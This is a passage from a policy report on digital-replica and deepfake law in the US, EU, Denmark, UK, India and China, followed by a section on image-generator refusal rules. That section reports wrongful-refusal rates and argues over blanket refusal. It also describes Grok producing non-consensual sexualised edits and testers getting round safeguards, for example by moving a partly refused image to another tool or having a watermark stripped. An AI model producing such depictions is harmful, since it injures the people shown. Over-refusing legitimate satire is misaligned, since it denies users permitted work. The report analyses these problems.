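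Supporters want a fast procedure because most people cannot afford to sue every time someone posts a fake. But the bill gives platforms good reason to process notices quickly without deciding whether they are valid.

A platform that obeys the agent's notice owes the actor nothing, but one that leaves the video up owes at least $25,000 plus the actor's legal fees if a court later decides that the video was not satire. Even a 1% chance of losing would cost $250 on average before legal fees, probably more than the platform earns from most videos. The bill limits damages for platforms that make reasonable mistakes about whether something is a digital replica, but not for platforms that correctly identify a replica and reasonably mistake it for satire.

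Cato cites studies in which between 5% and 70% of copyright takedown notices were false or improper. That range is too wide to predict how many replica notices would be wrong, but it shows that abuse of a similar system is a real problem. Cato also cites a calculation by a technology trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, that around 1,300 uploads could expose a service to $1 billion in damages. That total is based on the maximum of $750,000 per upload, which applies only to platforms that made no good-faith effort to comply.

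The sponsors' answer is the penalty for false notices and the counter-notice, which they added in 2026. The penalty is tougher than copyright law's, which has no minimum, and might deter a talent agency from sending thousands of automated complaints. It is less likely to deter someone who is hard to find or has no money. The counter-notice is a weaker safeguard. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a bill summary by the adult industry's trade association, notes that the notary requirement is stricter than the DMCA, which accepts an electronic signature. A satirist who meets the requirement still cannot make the platform restore the video.

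The objection about over-removal is therefore largely right. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring platforms to restore a video after 14 days if nobody has sued, and by allowing electronic signatures.

The Act would also put anonymous users at risk of being identified. Someone who has sent a takedown notice about a video could ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify the person who posted it. The applicant would have to swear to use the name only to protect rights under the Act, but no judge would first check whether the complaint had merit. An official could learn the name of an anonymous critic who had mocked them, even if the video was lawful satire. The sworn promise doesn't solve this, because the critic may be afraid of being identified at all.

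### Would platforms have to monitor every upload?

Cato says platforms would need broad filters to find all current and future content containing a replica, but the bill requires less. Video-sharing sites and similar platforms would have to remove later uploads only if they match the fingerprint of a file named in a notice. The fingerprint must be precise enough to make a false match effectively impossible. The bill says it creates no other duty to monitor, and it doesn't require services such as search engines or cloud storage to match fingerprints.

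So the platform would not have to search for new fakes of the actor, or for a different video with the same joke. But to catch exact copies, it would have to compare every new upload with its list of fingerprints, which is still a form of monitoring. Many large platforms already do this to find copyrighted works and child abuse material, but small ones would have to build or buy a system.

Fingerprints also don't capture how a file is used. If a media critic reposts the same file to discuss whether it is fair, the platform would have to remove that copy too, without a new notice. The clause on monitoring resolves the objection that platforms would have to search for every replica, but not the concern about lawful reuse.

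### Are satire and documentaries safe?

The bill excludes "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody if the use is "consistent with the public interest". It also excludes relevant uses in news, fleeting uses, and documentary or biographical portrayals of people as themselves. None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas.

Cato objects that the list of exclusions is closed and its conditions are vague. Cato reports that Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, told the committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". Even if Welch was right, an attack on a politician might still be criticism, which the bill also excludes. The example shows how readily a politician's allies might claim that a hostile video falls outside the exclusions.

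The bill's list of exclusions matters less in court than Cato suggests, because the First Amendment applies whether or not the bill mentions a particular kind of speech. The bill also lets a counter-notice rely on any "valid legal defense" beyond the listed exclusions. A judge could protect an unlisted work, perhaps by applying something like California's transformative use test. But by then the platform may have removed the video and the satirist may have had to pay a lawyer.

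Fiction has the least protection. None of the main exclusions applies if a film-maker casts a replica of an actor as a detective in an ordinary thriller. FIRE, a free speech organisation, objects that publicity law has traditionally been limited to advertising and merchandise, and that the bill would turn it into a broad property right. Supporters can reply that a replica can take an actor's job in a film as it can in an advertisement. That is a good argument against a studio that wants to avoid paying the actor, but weaker against a student who posts a free short film that the actor would never have appeared in.

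A documentary loses its exclusion if the replica gives the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. *Roadrunner*, a 2021 film about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, used an AI version of his voice to read a few lines he had written, without telling viewers which ones. Under the bill, his heirs could argue that the film gave this impression. A clear label could keep the film within the exclusion by preventing viewers from being misled, though it is not a defence in itself.

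### What did the court reject in *Kohls v. Bonta*?

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used a clone of her voice. That September, California passed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued. AB 2839 banned certain materially deceptive content about candidates and elections around voting time, and required labels on satire. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label materially deceptive content of this kind.

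Federal trial judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He held that the law restricted speech based on its content and that California had less restrictive options, including answering false speech with more speech. The label it required would also have filled Kohls's whole screen. Mendez also struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, but he did not decide whether its takedown duty violated the First Amendment.

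The NO FAKES Act would avoid some of these problems. It doesn't require satire to carry a label. Only the person depicted and others with a stake in the right, such as heirs or a record company, could sue under the bill, whereas AB 2839 let anyone who received the content sue. Congress, unlike a state, can also make exceptions to Section 230. Supporters can cite *Zacchini*, in which the Supreme Court let a performer enforce a publicity right against a news broadcaster, although that case involved a real performance.

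Mendez's reasoning about less restrictive options is harder to answer. Cato argues that existing laws already deal with the harms of deepfakes, and a court could agree when the replica shows a politician. The bill looks easiest to defend when a company clones a singer's voice to avoid hiring her, and hardest to defend when someone clones a candidate's voice to criticise the candidate.

During an election, the 14-day wait could also matter more than the exclusions. If a candidate sent a notice about Kohls's video ten days before the vote, a platform that followed the procedure could not restore it until after the election, even if Kohls replied within the hour.

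### Could performers still sign away their replicas?

Jennifer Rothman has warned about performers permanently giving up their publicity rights, and her warning applies to any new right that people can license. The bill addresses this by banning sales of the right during a person's lifetime, including forced transfers to creditors. This rejects part of *Haelan*, in which Judge Frank treated the right as something a ballplayer could grant outright. A licence could last no more than ten years, and would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. The bill as introduced let a representative sign for a living adult, but the committee's version requires the performer's own signature.

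Children would get more protection than adults. A court would have to approve a child's licence, which could last no more than five years and would end when the child turned 18. Neither the limits for children nor those for adults would apply to licences under a union agreement that addresses replicas.

These rules prevent a permanent transfer of rights, but an actor could still agree to bad terms. A new actor could grant one studio exclusive rights to a long, specific list of uses for ten years, perhaps most of a career. The bill sets no minimum fee and does not require the actor to have a lawyer. After the licence expired, the studio could keep using a finished replica under the original terms. It could continue selling an old film, for example, but would need a new licence to use a replica of the actor in a new one.

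### Where does the bill stand?

Groups that often disagree about AI support the bill, including SAG-AFTRA, the major record companies and Disney, as well as OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok. The committee approved it unanimously, but Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free speech concerns and Democrat Alex Padilla noted the duties the bill places on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

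On 30 September 2026, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected. He questioned whether the bill might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill's satire exclusion should protect *The Onion* in court, but it would not stop a cautious platform from removing a video after a complaint. Coons replied that the bill had already been through hearings and committee votes and was the most "ready-to-go" AI bill in Congress.

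Representatives Maria Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced a companion bill in the House, where the Judiciary Committee had not taken it up by late June, according to Donaldson. Congress had still not passed the Act on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, urged it to do so in an essay described in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026). If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

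## How do other countries protect face and voice?

China and much of Europe treat a face or voice mainly as part of a person rather than as something to sell. This often protects ordinary people better than the US right of publicity does. The UK has no general right of this kind, and Indian judges have created one mostly for celebrities.

### Denmark's right for everyone

On 8 October 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent. It would protect everyone's appearance and voice, as well as artists' performances, according to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026). Parliament still had to approve it, and Stampe hoped it would take effect around the turn of the year.

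Denmark's idea for a deepfake law dates from June 2025, when nine parties signed an agreement published by the Danish Ministry of Culture. The government then wrote a draft that was supposed to take effect on 1 July 2026. In February 2026, the European Commission asked Denmark to revise it. *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the Commission thought the draft might breach EU rules and make platforms liable for too much.

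The October bill may differ from that earlier text, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which contained two new rights. Section 73a would bar anyone from publishing a realistic imitation of any person's appearance, voice or movements, including a foreigner's, without consent, even for free and with no intent to harm. The publisher would have to prove consent. The person could later withdraw consent to future publication, although contract law would still govern any deal they had signed.

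Section 65a covered imitations of performances, such as a cloned voice of an author reading a book aloud. A fake television interview with the same author would fall under section 73a, because an interview is not a performance. Section 65a was limited to citizens and residents of the European Economic Area. Both rights lasted until 50 years after the year of the person's death, compared with 40 years in New York and 70 in California.

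Someone turned a profile photograph of Stampe herself into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told reporters that this crossed a line even if the video ended with the word "satire" or was on a satire page.

Under the 2025 draft, a court would first have to decide whether viewers might confuse the video with a real recording of Stampe. Giving her discreet elf ears might not prevent confusion, but turning her into an alien probably would. The ministry also thought that a clear AI label made confusion less likely, so a prominent label could take the video outside section 73a. Although the law was about consent, the draft did more to stop viewers being fooled than to give Stampe control over her own face, which was her complaint. Under the NO FAKES Act, a label would not be a defence.

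If viewers could still be fooled, the court would consider the exception for satire, parody, caricature and criticism of power. This exception did not cover misinformation that seriously threatened other people's rights or essential interests. According to a question in the Danish parliament's culture committee (*Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*), the Danish think tank Justitia objected that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation". The objection is serious. Stampe also mentioned hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge. A joke in which Hønge announces an absurd Greenland policy could be satire to one viewer and misinformation to another.

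Stampe admits that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (The News International, 2026) reported that she also wants technology companies to remove fakes quickly. Platforms will therefore usually decide whether a fake crosses the line long before a court does.

The draft relied mainly on the EU's Digital Services Act, under which platforms can become liable for illegal content they knowingly leave up. Making the imitation illegal in Denmark would give the person imitated a clear basis for a removal notice. They could also sue the publisher for compensation, but section 73a carried no criminal penalty. Arab Times' *Denmark eyes new law to stop AI deepfakes* noted that the law would apply only in Denmark, so a fake removed there could remain visible elsewhere.

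Critics also ask whether Denmark needs another right. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) pointed out that Danish law already prohibits identity theft and the unauthorised commercial use of someone's picture. The new right would matter most for a realistic fake that earns no money and is not improper enough to be a crime.

The Commission questioned whether intellectual property law should be used at all. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) explained that European countries have traditionally treated voice and image as personality rights that nobody can transfer. The Danish draft let people agree to transfer the right to use an imitation of them. That could bring to Europe the problem Jennifer Rothman described, in which performers sign away their identities. The right to withdraw consent would help, but performers who had signed a contract might have to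 pay to withdraw.

### The EU requires disclosure, not consent

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, gives different duties to companies that make AI generators and companies that use them. The maker must add a machine-readable mark to the output. A business that uses the generator to make a deepfake must "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self*). Works that are obviously satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to disclose under this rule.

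The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent.

German law can compensate a person whose voice is imitated, which Article 50 does not do. In August 2025, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis in German, for using an AI voice that sounded like Lehmann's in two videos. The court relied on Germany's general right of personality and based the sum on what a licence would have cost.

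If the YouTuber made the same videos today as part of a business, labelling the voice as AI-generated would satisfy Article 50. The label might also weaken an argument that Lehmann seemed to support the channel, but he would still not have agreed to the use of his voice or been paid for it. The AI Act's preamble states that complying with the disclosure rules does not make content lawful. Consent does not remove the duty to disclose either. If Lehmann licensed a clone of his voice for a film trailer, the studio would still need to disclose the clone.

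Disclosure protects the audience, but protecting the person copied requires consent. A company that treats disclosure as a substitute for consent could label every video correctly and still replace an actor who had refused the job.

Data protection law gives the person copied more control. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an imitation can be personal data if people can identify its subject. Anyone who processes it then needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent. A company can also argue that its legitimate interest outweighs the person's own. The person can ask what data the company holds, object to its use, request deletion and claim compensation for harm.

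These rights can also apply to a model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that some AI models are not anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice. A person could therefore use the GDPR to ask a website to delete an add-on that copies them, even before anyone uses it to make a fake.

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, but a photograph or recording falls under them only when software processes it to identify someone uniquely. A safety system does this when it compares uploaded faces with a list of protected people. A developer may therefore face stricter rules for checking whose face a user has uploaded than for animating it.

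In its *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025, the EU's highest court considered an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, using her real photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the site should have identified such sensitive advertisements before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. Because the ruling concerned sensitive data, it does not require platforms to check every face. But it does require more than removal after a complaint, which is all the NO FAKES Act would initially require.

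The GDPR has gaps too. It does not protect the dead, although EU countries can pass their own rules for them. It exempts purely personal or household activity, though that exemption would not normally cover a public post. Judges also have to balance data protection against free expression, so the GDPR does not give anyone a veto over satire or news.

### The UK protects reputation and data

UK law gives people no general right to control the use of their image. A famous person can sue for *passing off*, which usually means misleading customers about who made or approved a product. The claimant must prove a commercial reputation, a misleading message and resulting damage.

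The Formula One driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 over a manipulated photograph. A radio station had bought a picture of Irvine holding a mobile phone, replaced the phone with a radio marked "Talk Radio", and used the result in a brochure for advertisers. The Court of Appeal later raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, the least he would have charged for an endorsement.

An AI-generated version of that picture should lead to the same result. But if the brochure had prominently stated that Irvine had no connection with the station, he would have had a much weaker case. Rihanna won a similar claim against Topshop in 2015 because buyers were likely to think she had approved a T-shirt with her picture on it. The ruling did not give her a right to stop the sale of every shirt that showed her face.

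A private person with no commercial reputation cannot normally use passing off. Defamation law may help if a fake damages their reputation, and creating or sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent is a crime. For other fakes, the person may have to rely on the UK's version of the GDPR.

Data protection can also help performers whose voices are not famous. In 2025, the Scottish voice artist Gayanne Potter recognised her voice in an AI announcer on ScotRail trains. She had made recordings for the software company ReadSpeaker in 2021 and said she had not agreed to this use. Someone in her position can ask what recordings the company holds and its legal basis for using them. Much will depend on what the original contract allowed.

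In November 2026, actors including Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen signed an open letter by Equity, the UK actors' union. The letter urged the government to introduce "personality rights" to stop unauthorised deepfakes, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026). Such a right could let an actor object to a deepfake even if it was labelled as fake and implied no endorsement.

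The UK government has moved slowly. In a December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, it asked whether existing law was good enough and whether the UK needed a personality right. In a March 2026 report, it listed digital replicas as a subject for further work but did not create a right. Some caution is reasonable, because a broad right could give politicians and celebrities a new way to suppress impressions and criticism. But passing off is not an adequate substitute, because it mainly deals with whether customers were misled.

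### An Indian singer's case against AI tools

India has no statute specifically on personality rights. Judges have developed these rights from privacy, passing off and performers' rights, usually in cases brought by celebrities. In July 2024, the singer Arijit Singh asked the Bombay High Court to act against a long list of defendants, including AI services that could turn users' text or recordings into an imitation of his voice.

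In an interim order in *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures*, Justice R. I. Chagla held that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's personality rights. A service could therefore be liable for making the voice available, even if its users choose the words or songs. Tennessee's tool rule leads to a similar result only if copying a particular person is the tool's primary purpose or function.

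Singh had avoided endorsements for years, so his case, like Tom Waits's, concerned more than a lost fee. But Chagla stressed Singh's celebrity and the defendants' commercial gain, so the ruling would be much less useful to a schoolteacher whose pupils cloned her voice for a joke.

The order was also interim and did not follow a full trial. Singh sought protection for his vocal style and manner of singing as well as his voice. A final ruling that protected style and manner of singing separately from voice would go further than *Waits*, which did not protect style.

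Other Indian judges have been more cautious. In 2023, the Delhi High Court refused to stop an online game from using cricketers' names, statistics and drawn images on digital player cards without a licence. It held that the right of publicity is not absolute, and that people may use publicly available information about celebrities.

### A Chinese voice artist's claim

In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice artist surnamed Yin, who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. The software company sold the voice through resellers, and it ended up in an app that let users make it read any text. Yin found out when clips that sounded like Yin began to circulate online.

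The companies with the recordings argued that they had permission to use them. The court held that permission to use a recording does not include permission to clone the voice in it. In the NotebookLM case, Judge Breyer later drew a similar distinction between a recording and a voice.

China's Civil Code applies its rules on portraits to voices. The court held that this protection covers an AI voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can link it to a particular person by its tone, intonation and pronunciation, so Yin did not have to be famous. The media company and the software company had to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The app's operator had to apologise but did not owe damages, because it had bought the voice through a normal sale and was not at fault.

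The Code does not limit portrait rights to commercial uses, and it expressly forbids using information technology to forge someone's portrait. It has exceptions for purposes such as news reporting, and close relatives can sue over the portrait of someone who has died.

Chinese regulators have also imposed duties on toolmakers. Since January 2023, services that let users edit faces or voices have had to prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The rule doesn't require proof of consent, so a user can still lie.

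### Who has a claim, and against whom?

| Law | Who is protected | Is commercial use needed? | Does it reach the toolmaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2025 draft | Everyone, until 50 years after the year of death | No | Not for making a replica, only for publishing one |
| EU, Article 50 | The audience | No, but personal, non-professional use is exempt | Yes, it must mark the output |
| EU and UK data protection | Living, identifiable people | No, but household use is exempt | Yes, if it processes their data |
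| UK passing off | People with a commercial reputation | In practice, yes | Rarely |
| India, Singh order | Celebrities | Yes, on the reasoning in that case | Yes, if it offers a celebrity's voice |
| China, Civil Code | Anyone recognisable, with claims by relatives after death | No | Yes, if it builds a person's voice without consent |

If someone posted a realistic, unlabelled AI-generated video of a schoolteacher for free, the teacher would have a clear claim under the Danish draft and probably under China's Civil Code. In the UK, the teacher would have to try data protection or defamation. In India, the reasoning in Singh's case would offer little help.

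A claim against the developer would be harder in all these countries if the user made the video by uploading a photograph to a general-purpose model. The companies in the Singh and Yin cases offered a particular person's voice as part of a product, whereas this developer did not choose the teacher's face. Article 50 requires the developer to mark the video as AI-generated, but not to ask whether the teacher agreed.

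## Which requests to depict real people should a model refuse?

Most laws on digital replicas let the developer of a general-purpose model decide which requests to accept. The developer has to decide within seconds, from a typed sentence and perhaps a photograph, and usually can't tell whether the person depicted has agreed or where the user will post the result. Refusing a request can prevent harm that a later takedown wouldn't undo, but it can also block legitimate work by a cartoonist or a history teacher.

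### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also ban impersonation, non-consensual intimate content and the sexualisation of children. The likeness rule applies equally to celebrities and private people. It covers only depictions that viewers could take for real, so it allows a cartoon of a neighbour but not a photorealistic picture of police arresting that neighbour.

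The rule for uploaded photographs is stricter. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid users to reproduce anyone's likeness from an uploaded image "without express consent and all necessary rights", with no exception for cartoons, public figures or satire. Taken literally, this means that someone who turns a photograph of a birthday party into a drawing needs permission from every guest. OpenAI is unlikely to enforce this in full. When Kramer and colleagues uploaded photographs of celebrities and asked for new poses, ChatGPT usually complied. In practice, the term mainly makes the user responsible if something goes wrong.

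Children get more protection than adults. When OpenAI launched a new image generator in March 2025, it did not let users edit photographs of children, and it tried to block realistic pictures of public figures under 18. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on the generator, the software that checked uploads for children recognised 97% of the realistic children in a test set of nearly 4,000 images. About one in five of the images it labelled as realistic children were something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat unclear cases as children.

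The other large companies' written rules overlap with OpenAI's. Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery and impersonation meant to deceive, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary and artistic work. xAI's policy of January 2025 prohibits violating a person's right of publicity and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". Meta said in August 2025 that it allowed pictures of public figures but not nude or sexually suggestive ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, noted that Midjourney's guidelines prohibited images made for political campaigns or to influence an election, but the tool produced election disinformation in 65% of the group's test runs.

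The companies differ much more in what their tools will make. For *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok, xAI's chatbot, attempted all fifteen. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT depicted about half, and OpenAI's video app Sora showed only people who had opted in. Google's Gemini was among the strictest until a new release that October, after which it made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Swift. Attending a protest is neither shameful nor illegal, so the test mainly measured whether a tool would put a named person in an invented scene at all.

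### From blanket refusal to an opt-out list

OpenAI used to have a policy of refusing such requests. In January 2024 it said that its DALL-E image generator would decline to depict real people, including candidates (Kayser-Bril, *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*). In the month before that year's US election, it turned down more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the two main parties' candidates (Greene et al., 2025). The approach seems to have worked better than its rivals' did. When NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tried 20 prompts based on false news stories in 2024, DALL-E made 2 of the images, Midjourney 9 and Grok 16.

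The March 2025 generator let users request depictions of adult public figures by name, which the previous policy had prohibited. Limits on sexual, violent, hateful and illegal content applied to these requests, and public figures could opt out.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang argued that employees of an AI lab should not decide what everyone else may create. The company also didn't want to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it would let people decide for themselves. Jang thought that developers worry about the harm a picture might do but rarely consider the jokes and useful work that a refusal prevents. Nobody sees those losses, which is partly why a ban feels safe to the people who write it.

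OpenAI's own tests of its March 2025 image generator give some idea of how often safeguards block acceptable requests. Outside testers wrote prompts meant to get around the safeguards. With filters on prompts and finished images, the system broke OpenAI's rules 4.5% of the time and refused acceptable requests 5.9% of the time. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, violations fell to 2.9% but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts that resembled real use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1% either way. Wrongful refusals therefore mainly affect requests close to the limits of what the rules allow, which include much political satire. Even on the realistic prompts, the filters had a violation rate of about 7%.

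OpenAI's opt-out list is harder to defend than its decision to end blanket refusals. The person depicted has to discover that the list exists, find the form, and deal with every other company separately. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether public figures would rush to sign up. BGR, a technology site, asked where the list was and why OpenAI had not announced it before the launch. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) noted that many depictions of public figures were being generated, and suggested that politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could. If politicians with press offices don't know about the form, a local councillor or a moderately popular streamer probably doesn't either.

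Jang wrote that the opt-out list was for "anyone who can be depicted by our models", but OpenAI's user guide, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), offered the opt-out form to public figures. A reader of Jang's post asked what would happen to "normal" people. A model usually can't draw them from a name alone, but a user can upload their photograph. To honour such a person's objection, OpenAI would then have to compare the uploaded face with a stored one, which the GDPR makes harder in Europe.

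Under an opt-in rule, a model refuses to depict a real person who has not given permission. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) describes how OpenAI tightened Sora's rules after the actor Bryan Cranston complained, so the company has accepted this principle for video. OpenAI told CJR that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raises important concerns about likeness and deception.

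Opt-in and opt-out rules can both block satire. Few politicians would agree to be mocked, which is the usual objection to opt-in. But under opt-out, ChatGPT could refuse to make cartoons as well as fake photographs of a president who fills in the form. The people most likely to use the opt-out list are those with lawyers and publicists, who are also the people satirists most want to draw.

Jang's reasons justify allowing pictures of public figures, but not treating a person's silence as consent to a realistic picture of something that never happened. A better default would let anyone make an obvious caricature of a public figure, even one who objects, but require consent or a good reason for a realistic invented scene. OpenAI's usage policies, as written, now come close to this because they require consent for uses that could confuse people about what is real.

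ChatGPT has often not followed such a rule. The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) describes how a reporter used it that spring to make deepfakes of the FBI taking Elon Musk away, world leaders having medical emergencies and leading American politicians wearing Nazi items. OpenAI replied that it wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies.

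### How OpenAI checks a request

Suppose a student uploads a photograph of a classmate and types "make this look like a beach holiday". OpenAI's recent image models, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, can stop the request at three points.

1. Before image generation starts, software checks whether the prompt breaks the rules. In Images 2.5 a language model does this. The student's sentence looks harmless, so it would probably pass.
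2. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to apply its content rules to both words and pictures, checks the text and the photograph. In Images 2.5, OpenAI also analyses the two together to look for malicious edits, which matters here because neither is suspicious alone.
3. The same safety model checks the finished picture before the student sees it. If the generator has put the classmate in a revealing swimsuit, this is the last chance to block it.

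OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how often these checks fail. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden images and ran them through the model. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which images broke its rules. It then counted how many of those the prompt check or the image check would have caught. The model's thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing, produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

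| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The checks missed 3.9% of violating images in standard mode (27 of 685) and 12.5% in thinking mode. Missed violations made up about 0.9% of all images generated in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode, so a user was no more likely to receive a forbidden image in thinking mode. Thinking mode turns many bad requests into acceptable pictures, and the violations that remain seem to be harder to catch.

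OpenAI tested Sunburst and Flare, two versions of its September 2026 model Images 2.5, against the older Images 2.0 on the same set of hostile prompts. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of prompts led to an undetected forbidden image with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the new model may be no safer than the old one.

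People make so many images that even very rare failures matter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports over 3 billion a week across ChatGPT and the company's developer service. The 1% figures come from prompts designed to cause trouble, so they can't be applied to that total. But if even one ordinary image in a million were a harmful fake of a real person, there would be more than 3,000 such fakes a week.

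OpenAI does not publish a separate failure rate for depictions of real people, the figure that would matter most to someone worried about their own face. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", together with religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and several other things. Sunburst's failure rate for the whole category was 1.64%. The rate for real people could be much higher or lower, and some fakes of real people presumably count as sexual or political violations instead. OpenAI could fix this by marking every test prompt that involves a real person and reporting those results separately.

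Even that figure would leave out consent, which OpenAI's central rule on likeness depends on. A grader can recognise nudity or a swastika, but it can't determine from a realistic party photograph whether the woman shown agreed to be depicted.

Outside tests from October 2026 suggest that the safeguards also work unevenly. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator made false images about candidates in the US midterm elections 80% of the time. In OpenAI's own test, Sunburst let through forbidden political images for only 0.35% of prompts. The two tests used different prompts, but a gap this large may also mean that OpenAI doesn't count many disparaging fakes of politicians as violations. *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports that Google's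 generator illustrated all 30 false claims in an earlier NewsGuard test, including some about politicians.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found ChatGPT more careful that same October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, where earlier in the year it had sometimes produced realistic fakes. Those prompts asked for scenes and documents, such as someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, and did not focus on named candidates. ChatGPT may therefore be stricter about fake events than about fakes of particular politicians.

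A cartoon is a good compromise if users can't make it realistic, but they can sometimes undo a partial refusal with another tool. When the Brennan Center asked Runway, another AI generator, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it drew ordinary letters instead. The testers then gave that picture to Gemini, which added ballots when asked. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal is sometimes better. Developers also need to apply a rule to every version of a product. In the Brennan Center's first tests, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a watermark calling it fictional, while the faster version removed the watermark when asked. OpenAI has since fixed this.

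### What happened with Grok

The biggest scandal over these tools began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X replied to women's photographs with straightforward requests for Grok to undress them. Grok often put the woman in a tiny bikini and posted the picture publicly, where she and her followers could see it. Some of the pictures showed children. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) gives an early count of at least 20,000 images since 25 December. Campaigners later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days.

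xAI, which owned X at the time, responded in stages. It first threatened to suspend users who made illegal content. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, though people could still use the separate Grok app without paying. Around 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing on the network, for subscribers as well. Reporters still managed to get sexualised images out of Grok after that.

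Only the ban on revealing edits was a rule about what the model should refuse. The threat of suspension and the paywall did little about the pictures themselves. A suspension comes only after someone has made the image, and it may not deter much on a network with many anonymous accounts. A subscription gives the company a payment record, but it also let people buy the ability to digitally undress a stranger.

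xAI could have had such a rule from the start. Its own policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, and other companies had technology to enforce a ban. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's generator had broken its rules only about 1–3% of the time in tests of erotic content. Those tests were not limited to photographs of real people, so they don't prove that xAI could have caught every edit, but they make it hard to argue that failures on this scale were unavoidable.

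The bikini edits expose a weakness in rules that consider only the finished picture. A photograph of an adult in a bikini is normal, and a nudity check on the output would allow it. The harm came from editing a clothed woman's photograph to remove her clothes without asking her. To catch this, a developer has to compare the original photograph with the requested change, as OpenAI says it now does in Images 2.5.

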